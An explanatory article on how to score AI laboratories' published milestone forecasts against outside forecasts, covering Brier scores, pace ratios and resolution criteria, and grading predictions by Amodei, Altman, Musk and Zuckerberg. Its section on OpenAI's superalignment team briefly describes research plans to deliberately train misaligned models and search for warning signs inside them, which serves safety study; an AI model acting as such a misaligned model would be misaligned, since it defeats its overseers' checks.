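# How reliable are AI laboratories' own forecasts of research milestones, compared with outside forecasts?

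## What are internal and external forecasts of AI milestones, and how are they scored?

An AI milestone is a capability or event whose arrival people can check, such as a certain score on a public test or a system that does a research assistant's work. Companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish predicted dates for such milestones. Outside forecasts come from expert panels, users of forecasting platforms, and researchers who extrapolate measured trends. Most public attention goes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term without an agreed definition that roughly means an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people do.

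Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades and have changed over time. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers' median estimate was 2060 for the year by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task. A year later, the median was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, reports both figures and notes that some laboratory leaders expect AGI within one to four years.

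An *internal forecast* is a forecast that a research organisation or its staff make about their own field of work, whether or not they publish it. An *external forecast* comes from people who do not work for the organisations building the systems. Most of the difficulty in comparing the two lies in working out what each side predicted and finding a scoring method that does not reward lucky guesses.

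### Forecasts, goals and possibilities

A forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by some date, or at least puts it above 50%. Many published dates are instead goals or statements of possibility. A *dated goal* is a result that an organisation will try to reach by a date, whether or not it thinks success is likely. A "could happen" statement means only that the event is possible by that date.

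Anthropic has published its best-known date in more than one of these forms. In an October 2024 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "powerful AI", his preferred term for something like AGI, could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. Discussing the essay with Bloomberg, he called 2026 the earliest date and not necessarily the most likely one, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. In its March 2025 letter advising the White House on AI policy, Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On the web page announcing the letter, however, Anthropic stated an expectation with an earlier end date, writing "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and attributed this view to Amodei's essay.

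Sarma and colleagues later repeated the stronger wording, "will emerge", but cited the letter, where the wording is "could emerge". Amodei returned to the weaker form in January 2026, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or possibly considerably further out.

*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an analysis by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, takes "we expect" to mean a probability above 50% and "could" to mean perhaps above 25%, and assumes about 50% for the sake of argument. The same letter also states flatly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Redwood Research reads that as maybe 80%. These statements might be consistent, with a firm belief about 2029 and a looser one about 2027, but readers have to supply every probability themselves.

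OpenAI's goals were also reported as predictions. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced goals of an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). The Information reported the announcement as a "very specific prediction" of what OpenAI expects to have. That reading is partly understandable, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the dates internal goals but also said that OpenAI might be quite wrong about them, which people say more often of predictions than of ambitions. Redwood Research, which quotes him, could not tell how much of his statement was a forecast rather than a target.

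### Three kinds of milestone

How well anyone can check a date depends on what the date is for.

**Public benchmark scores** are the easiest to check. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring method, so a forecast about one can be resolved on the day somebody posts a result. But benchmarks become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge across 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts roughly 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and Sarma and colleagues report that leading models have since scored in the high 80s, too close together for the test to separate them. It can also be unclear which system earned a score. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard, and it differed substantially from the version Meta released, so forecasters could reasonably dispute whether the entry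 counted as a "Llama 4" result.

**Capabilities measured only inside a laboratory** are harder to score. One example is OpenAI's research intern, a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company estimates the success of its coding agents. An AI classifier judges whether each agent finished the task a researcher gave it, and the published success rates exclude uncertain outcomes. OpenAI calls these efforts preliminary and says that its usage figures cover most use, but not all. Outsiders cannot rerun the classifier because they don't have the agents' sessions.

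**Broad thresholds** such as AGI attract the most forecasts and have the least settled meaning. Wording alone can shift a forecast by decades. In one survey, researchers gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Altman has cited this problem as a reason to prefer a narrower target, saying he would rather define an automated AI researcher than "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI" (TechRadar, *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, 2025).

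Two definitions now in use show how far apart careful people can be. One is the four-part description of powerful AI that Anthropic gave the White House. The other comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and proven forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The panel's version stands in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). (A superforecaster is a person selected for high measured accuracy in past forecasting tournaments.)

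| | Anthropic's "powerful AI" | The panel's AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners | Outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards |
| Breadth | Most disciplines | Every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its economically useful non-physical tasks |
| Autonomy | Works through tasks lasting hours, days or even weeks | Not specified |
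| Physical world | Controls laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections | Outside the definition |
| Availability | Not specified | On commercial sale |
| Cost | Not specified | At most five times the cost of equivalent human labour |
| Who decides | Not specified | More than half of the panel's members |

A system could meet either threshold without meeting the other. One that outperformed Nobel laureates in biology and mathematics, but that its maker kept in-house, would meet most of Anthropic's description and completely fail the panel's. A cheap commercial system could outperform nine in ten accountants, translators and lawyers at their work without approaching a Nobel laureate's ability in any field. So if Anthropic forecasts 2027 and the panel's median expert forecasts 2050, they disagree partly about the future and partly because they are answering different questions.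 Nobody can tell from the dates alone how much of the gap comes from each.

The definitions also vary within a single source. Amodei's essays add that millions of copies of the system could run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed, but the White House letter omits this. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's article describes the threshold as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is much harder than beating the 90th percentile.

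### Resolution criteria

A resolution criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a forecast came true. A usable criterion specifies the event, the required level of performance, which systems count, the deadline, and who decides the outcome. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI described the event but gave only a vague deadline, and Redwood Research, an outside group, tried to specify the rest.

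It defined "powerful AI" as systems that can automate AI research and development almost entirely, do nearly all the remote scientific work of any given company in most relevant fields, and automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. It took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year or, charitably, the first half, and proposed to call the forecast clearly false if AI systems obviously lack these abilities at the start of July 2027.

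That is a big improvement but still leaves gaps. "Obviously" covers only clear failures, and people would disagree about the grade if AI had automated most AI research but few office jobs. Redwood Research also notes that employees of AI companies could judge the research test quite easily, while public evidence might lag if a company kept its best system to itself. That company would then hold most of the evidence for grading its own forecast, and it would have the most to lose from a bad grade.

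Forecasting platforms must write questions that someone can settle, so they choose concrete targets, which tend to be narrower than what most people mean by AGI and therefore easier to hit. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes platform dates earlier than survey dates, regardless of what the forecasters believe about AI.

Intermediate predictions let a lab and outside forecasters learn something before a forecast's distant final date. Redwood Research wanted such predictions from Anthropic but found few, so it reconstructed what Anthropic should expect along the way. In its reconstruction, research engineers work 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times as fast by June, and around five times as fast by September.

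### The Brier score and calibration

Once a forecast has a probability and a criterion, scoring it takes one line of arithmetic. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For several forecasts, take the mean:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is its outcome. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 whatever happens.

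Because the error is squared, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and announces p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 60% and says 60% can expect a score of 0.24. Saying 90% to sound bold raises the expected score to 0.33.

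In an invented example, a laboratory names three milestones for the coming year and gives each an 80% chance, while an outsider gives each 30%. If one milestone is reached, the laboratory's mean score is (0.04 + 0.64 + 0.64) / 3 = 0.44 and the outsider's is (0.49 + 0.09 + 0.09) / 3 = 0.22. If two are reached, the laboratory scores better than the outsider. The last column shows the score of someone who gave every milestone a 0% chance.

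| Milestones that arrive | Laboratory (80% each) | Outsider (30% each) | "Nothing will arrive" (0% each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

The laboratory's forecast scores better than the outside forecast when more than 55% of the milestones arrive on time, because 55% is the midpoint between the two forecasts. With three milestones, the laboratory needs at least two to arrive on time, so if exactly two are due to arrive in time and one slips from December to January, the outside forecast scores better instead.

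With only three milestones, chance can easily make the worse forecaster score better. If the outsider is exactly right that each milestone has a 30% chance, and the milestones are independent, two or more will still arrive 21.6% of the time, and the laboratory will look like the better forecaster. With thirty independent milestones, the laboratory would look better only about 0.2% of the time. In practice, one laboratory's milestones are linked because they depend on the same staff, chips and research bets. A single delay can push back all of them, so thirty milestones may provide little more information than three.

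Calibration is a second test. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Measuring calibration takes even more data than comparing Brier scores, because the forecasts have to be grouped by probability and each group needs enough cases. Forecasts can also be well calibrated but useless because they don't distinguish likely milestones from unlikely ones. For example, if a third of all milestones arrive on time, someone who gives every milestone a 33% chance of doing so is well calibrated.

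Forecasts of AGI cannot be scored yet because AGI has not happened. Sarma and colleagues warn that accuracy on short-term, well-specified questions does not guarantee accuracy on a distant, vaguely defined one. They add that AI researchers know the field but are not trained forecasters, while superforecasters have the opposite problem. There is no evidence yet on how to weigh the two groups' forecasts.

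### Baselines and the time horizon

A score means little without a baseline. The simplest is no change, a forecast that none of the milestones will arrive, shown in the right-hand column above. With one arrival out of three, the laboratory's 0.44 is worse than this baseline's 0.33. With two, both forecasters beat the baseline comfortably. Since some AI milestones usually do arrive, no change is a low bar, and a fairer test is whether a forecaster does better than extending the existing trend.

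Forecasters most often extend the trend in *time horizon*, a measure that the evaluation organisation METR introduced in 2025. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has an AI system attempt the same tasks, and finds the task length at which the system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the system completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the system itself may finish in minutes. The horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. In late 2025, Redwood Research extended METR's trend to the end of 2026 and got a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success but only about 3 hours at 80%. These figures apply to tidy benchmark tasks. To estimate the horizon on real engineering work inside an AI company, Redwood Research halved METR's figures and labelled the halving a guess.

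The baseline assumes that the horizon keeps doubling at its past rate. If it doubles every D months, a horizon of H hours today becomes H × 2^(t/D) after t months. From 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. On 20 April 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute opened a survey of its panel, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. At the seven-month rate, that figure would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The median expert also forecast 3.4 hours, though the experts may have reached that number by other methods.

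An extrapolation also depends on how many years of data the analyst fits. Sarma and colleagues note signs that the doubling has sped up, and with a doubling time of four months, the same starting point gives 6.4 hours at the end of 2026. The choice of years can therefore make a forecaster look skilled or unskilled, so the analyst should fix it before the results come in.

### The pace ratio, and why goals resist scoring

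Many laboratory statements give a date but no probability. These are easier to score with the pace ratio, which is the predicted time to reach a milestone divided by the actual time. If a forecaster predicted 12 months and the milestone took 16, the ratio is 12/16, or 75%, meaning progress ran at three quarters of the predicted speed. A ratio above 100% means the milestone came early. For example, METR's 80% figure for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model passed three hours in May 2026. Redwood Research's extrapolation had put that level at the end of December, so the ratio is above 200%.

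The same arithmetic shows how fast progress must be to meet a deadline. Redwood Research calculated that reaching powerful AI by March 2027 would require the remaining events in *AI 2027*, a published scenario of very rapid progress, to happen in about 60% of the time the scenario gives them. Progress would have to be roughly 1.7 times as fast as in a scenario that many readers already found extreme.

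The ratio can be calculated exactly only for milestones that have been reached. If a milestone was forecast to take 12 months and has not been reached after 16, its ratio is at most 75%, and that upper limit falls every month. Leaving out overdue milestones would limit the record to forecasts that went reasonably well, so an accurate tally has to include them with their upper limits.

Evaluators can also calculate a pace ratio for a dated goal, though it describes delivery more than foresight. They cannot calculate a Brier score, because the formula needs a probability and a goal does not include one. Assuming 100% would be unfair to an organisation that said it might totally fail, and assuming 50% would be arbitrary. A company may sensibly set targets it expects to miss two times in three, since staff then aim higher, while another that meets every goal may only have set easy ones. Unlike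 a forecaster, the organisation setting the goal can also move staff and chips to the project as the date approaches and, in some cases, decide what counts as success. An organisation that wants credit for foresight can easily fix this by publishing a probability beside the goal.

Statements that something "could happen" are even harder to score, because almost no outcome could prove them wrong. Suppose powerful AI has not arrived by July 2027. If Anthropic's "could" meant 50%, its Brier score on that question is 0.25. If it meant 25%, the score is about 0.06, where lower is better. Redwood Research gave a probability of about 6%, so its score does not depend on interpretation. It would score 0.004, or 0.88 if powerful AI had arrived by then.

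### People who fit neither group

Some of the most active people in the field are hard to classify as internal or external forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, used to work at OpenAI. By the definition above, his forecasts became external when he left, but he still had a sense of how the company worked and what it was trying. That knowledge becomes outdated at an unknown rate. The expert panel includes industry leaders, so some of its forecasts counted as external may come from people with an inside view.

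Evaluators also fall between internal and external forecasters. METR does not build frontier models, but a laboratory may give an evaluator access before release, and for those weeks the evaluator knows things that the public does not. Funding can make the distinction even less clear. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems for it did not know this, according to Sarma and colleagues, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

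Classifying forecasters as internal or external by their employer on the date of the forecast is crude, but anyone can check it. A careful record would also note each forecaster's access and financial stake at the time, and would calculate the scores with and without the mixed cases. If the ranking changes, it depended on a handful of people who could be placed in either group.

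## What have AI laboratories predicted, and what happened?

Governments funded artificial intelligence projects with fixed deadlines long before today's laboratories existed. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason over stored knowledge, understand speech and pictures, and converse with their users. By 1992 its engineers had built working parallel prototypes, but these fell far short of the planned machines. The New York Times reported as the project ended that it had failed to meet many of its ambitious goals.

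The Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded from 2013 to 2023, grew out of a similar promise. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said in 2009 that a detailed artificial human brain was possible within ten years. In 2015 an official mediation report faulted the project's leaders and the European Commission for raising unrealistic expectations. The project spent about €600 million and produced brain atlases and computing tools that neuroscientists use, but it did not simulate a human brain. Both programmes completed most of their narrow technical work but did not fulfil the broad promise that had attracted the money.

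The table lists comparable statements from AI companies and their leaders and employees. "Open" means the deadline had not passed by early December 2026. Several of the quotations come from jessicata, a writer who collects and grades AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong.

| Date | Who | Statement | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years" | July 2027 | Open, but OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 |
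| 2024 | Elon Musk, xAI | AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | AI that works as "a sort of mid-level engineer", probably in 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Late at Anthropic, missed for the industry |
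| March 2025 | Dario Amodei | AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months | March 2026 | Not checkable as worded; it had not happened |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei | Anthropic "may" reach its third AI safety level "this year" | End of 2025 | Met, by Anthropic's own decision |
| April 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg | AI writes "most of the code" for Meta's AI projects in 12 to 18 months | October 2026 | Not checkable from outside |
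| June 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2026 "will likely see" systems that "can figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | Met, on a modest reading |
| June 2025 | Sam Altman | 2027 "may see" robots that "can do tasks in the real world" | End of 2027 | Not checkable |
| 2025 | Elon Musk | Digital superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Open for a few more weeks |
| 2025 | Julian Schrittwieser, Anthropic | Models work alone for "full days (8 working hours) by mid-2026" | Mid-2026 | Met at 50% success, missed at 80% |
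| June 2026 | Anthropic | Second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion | End of June 2026 | Met and exceeded |

### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei made the best-known of these forecasts on 10 March 2025, while answering a question about jobs. The transcript is in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He thought AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by 10 September 2025 at the latest. He expected programmers to still specify what the software should do, choose the overall design and judge whether it was secure. AI would make them more productive until it learned to do those things too.

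Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to count it, so anyone grading the forecast has to choose. jessicata listed it as false "in the relevant sense", which did not mean lines of code. A reader objected that lines are a fairly natural way to measure an amount of code. The counterargument was that a simple script can generate any number of lines, so a worldwide count means very little. Redwood Research concluded in November 2025 that the forecast had not come true, though it called the situation somewhat complicated. It thought AI probably wrote a majority of the code Anthropic committed and a larger share of things like single-use scripts.

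Published figures for the share of code written by AI vary widely with the date and the method of counting. Fortune (2026) collected several in January, including one from Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, and said that AI wrote all of his code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives a figure for merged code, meaning code added to the company's shared codebase. The most recent figure comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, which Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) describes.

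| Whose code | What counts | AI's share | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site | Python functions | About 29% | End of 2024, in a study published in January 2026 |
| Microsoft | Code at the company, according to its chief executive | About 30% | April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Code company-wide, according to a spokesperson | 70–90% | January 2026 |
| Anthropic | Lines merged to production | Over 80% | May 2026 |
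| Anthropic | All code, including scripts and experiments, as its leaders estimate it | 90% or more | Before June 2026 |
| Anthropic | "Contributions" to the codebase | Over 90% | September 2026 |
| Boris Cherny | His own code | 100% | January 2026 |

If Amodei meant the software industry, he was wrong. According to Fortune, Cherny was still predicting in January 2026, four months after Amodei's deadline, that most of the industry would see figures like his own and Anthropic's "in the coming months". The GitHub share does not measure how far short the industry fell, because the study's data end in 2024, before Amodei made his forecast.

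If Amodei meant Anthropic, he was right that Claude's share of the code would rise, but it reached 90% later than he forecast. Before Claude Code launched in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. A March 2025 forecast of no change would have been wrong by more than 80 percentage points within two years. But the share of merged lines was still described as "more than 80%" in May 2026, and Anthropic did not report more than 90% until September. If the two figures measure the same thing, the share reached 90% between 14 and 18 months after the forecast. Amodei's outer limit was six months, so the pace ratio is between 33% and 43%.

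However, the two figures may not measure the same thing. Anthropic says its May figure is conservative because its system for attributing lines has gaps and some of the unattributed lines are auto-generated, not written by people. Infobae points out that the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also warns investors in the prospectus that outsiders have not verified several of its operating metrics.

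A high share is also weak evidence of how much human work AI has replaced. The share is A / (A + H), where A is the amount AI writes and H is the amount people write. Suppose a programmer used to write 100 lines a day. AI's share is 90% if it takes over 90 of those lines, but also if the programmer still writes all 100 and AI adds 900 more.

Anthropic's figures are closer to the second case than most people would guess. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If 20% of that did not come from Claude, that portion would be 1.6 times the entire 2024 volume. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, a report on the amended prospectus, the average engineer's daily volume in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Even 10% of that would be more than 4.5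 times the entire 2024 volume. Engineers were surely not typing that much by hand, so either Claude's true share was far above 90% or much of the rest was auto-generated or unattributed. The jump from 8 to 45 times in one quarter also suggests that the two documents may count code differently.

None of these is a measure of productivity. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. When it polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the real number was somewhat lower. Redwood Research noted that a few months earlier, when AI was probably already writing most of the committed code, Anthropic staff put their speed-up at only 20–40%.

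Amodei's second forecast, that AI might write essentially all code by March 2026, cannot be wrong because he said "may". AI was writing essentially all of Cherny's code by January, but it was still not writing essentially all of his company's code by May.

In 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the underlying trend had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there", though he would not have predicted the specific direction of code. That margin is excellent for a ten-year forecast but poor for a forecast of three to six months, and it would be longer than the entire forecast period for most of the near-term dates that laboratories publish.

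Amodei made two other predictions in the March 2025 conversation. He had "70 or 80 percent confidence" that AI with the intelligence of Nobel Prize winners would arrive in two to four years, one of the few laboratory forecasts to include a probability. He also said Anthropic might reach the third of its safety levels that year. That level covers models that could let an unskilled person do weapons-related work that otherwise requires something like a doctorate in virology. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the protections for that level to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold.

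### Mid-level engineers and full working days

Zuckerberg said on Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2025 that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could do the job of a mid-level software engineer. He did not define the job, but a mid-level engineer normally takes a loosely described problem and works out how to solve it.

Anthropic has published a rough test of that ability. It sorts its staff's Claude Code sessions by difficulty and has another copy of Claude judge whether the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That implies a rate of about 26% in late 2025, which is too low for the engineer Zuckerberg described. His forecast therefore missed its date, at least at one of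 the companies best placed to fulfil it. The May 2026 figure is much closer to what he described, but Anthropic is using its own model to grade its own product, and the mix of tasks changes from month to month.

Zuckerberg said in July 2026 that AI agents were advancing more slowly than he had expected. Heads of AI companies rarely volunteer this, and it counts in his favour. In April 2025 he also forecast that AI would write most of the code for Meta's own AI projects within 12 to 18 months, and he specified that he did not mean autocomplete. That deadline passed in October 2026. Whether he was right depends on how Meta counts its code, which involves the same difficulties as Anthropic's figures.

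Schrittwieser's forecast was much easier to grade, because METR measures the same quantity. He extended the trend in time horizons and concluded that models would work alone through an eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, so by that measure his forecast came true months early. At an 80% success rate, the best figure in May 2026 was a little over three hours. He did not say which rate he meant, though most employers would probably want the higher one.

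### Solving superalignment in four years

In July 2023 OpenAI set itself a goal with a deadline, a budget and a rule for judging success. Most laboratory announcements don't include all three. The goal concerned alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, for systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) named Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, as leaders of a new team. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

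The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person and then run many copies of it, rather than solve the whole problem by hand. To trust the first such system, the team would need a training method that still worked on tasks too hard for people to check, and automated searches for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. It would also need a final test in which researchers deliberately trained misaligned models to see whether their methods caught them. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, has a section on the four-year deadline.

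OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and said success was not guaranteed. A footnote defined success as producing evidence and arguments that convince "the machine learning and safety community" that the problem has been solved. This criterion is better than most because it leaves the judgement to people outside the company. But that community has no procedure for reaching a verdict, and its members disagree about a lot.

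The team lasted a little over ten months. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was folding the team into its broader research. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune then spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra chips (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Leike, however, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". One source told Kahn that OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or almost nothing until a big allocation in year four.

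OpenAI's pledge of computing power is easier to assess than its research goal, and the available testimony indicates that the company did not keep the pledge. The deadline for the research goal is not until July 2027. But Altman's June 2025 essay still listed solving the alignment problem as the first thing to do, and Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that he said in September 2026 that even a 10% risk of AI causing human extinction by the end of the decade was unacceptable. These statements suggest that OpenAI is not on course to meet the goal.

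Anthropic, a competitor, has made progress on part of OpenAI's plan. In December 2023 OpenAI's team had published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a version of this problem to agents running on Claude. It measured how much they narrowed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Still, the agents were fairly close to the automated researcher that OpenAI wanted, and they arrived within the four years.

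### Musk's moving date and Altman's calendar

In 2024 Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. This prediction is "mostly false" in jessicata's list, with the caveat that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and would arrive in 2026 "for sure". The second forecast was more confident and set a more demanding standard, but both put the milestone at most about two years away.

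A few weeks remain before the second deadline, but evidence from 2026 makes the prediction very unlikely to come true. Anthropic tested whether its models could choose a better next step than its researchers had chosen in real research sessions. In 129 cases where the researcher had taken a detour, its best model in April did better 64% of the time. In 127 cases where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time, whereas a system smarter than any human at anything should do better in most of those cases too.

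Altman's predictions were less definite. His June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* has one sentence for each of three years. The sentence for 2025 describes agents that had already arrived, so it isn't a forecast. For 2026 he expected systems that could find novel insights. On a modest reading, the experiment on weak supervisors satisfies that, since the agents proposed and tested hypotheses that no one had given them. If an insight has to change how a field thinks, people could argue for years about whether the prediction came true. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, called Altman's timetable bold apart from the "may". The sentence about robots doing tasks in the real world in 2027 is also open to interpretation, and read literally it was already true, because factory robots have done such tasks for decades.

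OpenAI later published a more careful version of the same idea. It expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, though it said it could be wrong. "Very small" is still vague, but the forecast gives a date for each size of discovery, so readers can notice if progress stalls between them.

In the same 2025 essay, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", and in July 2026 he told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses people and progress becomes very hard to predict. Neither statement comes with a test that could show it to be false.

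### A plan that was too low

Some forecasts have been too low. According to the French technology site Clubic, Amodei said in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year, but that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter. This is weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance, because the plan and the outcome became public together, and outsiders could not have checked the plan if growth had fallen short.

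Comparing 80 with 10 also makes the error look larger than it was. An annualised rate is how much something would grow in a year if its growth over a shorter period continued. Growth of 80-fold a year means roughly tripling every quarter, because 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, while tenfold a year means multiplying by about 1.8 every quarter. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, has published quarterly revenue from Anthropic's prospectus, and the annualised rates can be calculated from it in the same way.

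| Quarter | Revenue | Compared with previous quarter | Annualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | | |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | 2.3 times | 29-fold |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | 2.4 times | 36-fold |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | 1.5 times | 5-fold |

Quarterly revenue averages over three months, so it shows a surge later and less sharply than monthly revenue does. This probably explains much of the gap between 29-fold and Amodei's 80-fold. Even so, growth was far above the plan for two quarters and then fell below it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks growth will probably pick up again in the fourth quarter.

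Anthropic's plan for tenfold annual growth looks fairly accurate over a longer period. According to Business Standard, revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024. The plan implied about 56 times, so revenue was about 50% higher than planned and grew nearly 13-fold a year. The larger mistake was in the timing, because much of the growth came within six months, which is too little time to build data centres. Revenue may also understate demand, because a shortage of capacity limits sales.

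Anthropic's forecasts a few weeks ahead were much better. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, the company told investors in June 2026 to expect $10.9 billion of revenue and $559 million of operating profit in the quarter about to end, and an annualised run rate above $50 billion by the end of July. Revenue was about 6% above the forecast, operating profit was $974 million, and the run rate reached $65 billion in July. A company near the end of a quarter already knows most of its results, and companies usually give investors figures they expect to beat.

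### What arrives on time

Forecasts of measured quantities were generally the most accurate. Schrittwieser's working-day forecast and Anthropic's revenue guidance each gave a number and a date for a quantity that was already being measured. Amodei's code forecast also gave a number and a date, but there was no agreed measure, and the milestone came about a year late. Errors on these milestones went in both directions.

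Milestones that companies assess themselves also tended to arrive on schedule, including Anthropic's third safety level and OpenAI's research intern. This is weak evidence that the companies forecast well, because each one judged whether its own forecast had come true.

Forecasts that compared AI with people did badly. Musk's first date for AI "smarter than any human" passed, his second is about to, and the AI "mid-level engineer" that Zuckerberg predicted for 2025 did not appear that year. Each description covers hundreds of separate abilities, and the forecast fails if any important one lags. AI's abilities have been very uneven, so at least one important ability usually lags.

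Promises to solve a research problem fared worst. They are also the hardest to grade, because the programme that made the promise tends to change before the deadline. OpenAI dissolved its team with more than three years left, and the Human Brain Project changed its leadership and aims. Each type of forecast has only two or three cases, so the ranking could easily change with a few more.

The larger problem is how predictions are selected for such lists. People remember and repeat bold forecasts, and bold forecasts about AI mostly predict rapid progress. Of the 11 predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded, one was correct, one was partly correct and nine were false. Eight of the nine false predictions overestimated progress, and the ninth, jessicata's own, underestimated language models. The list includes a warning that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to think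 AI will be impressive soon.

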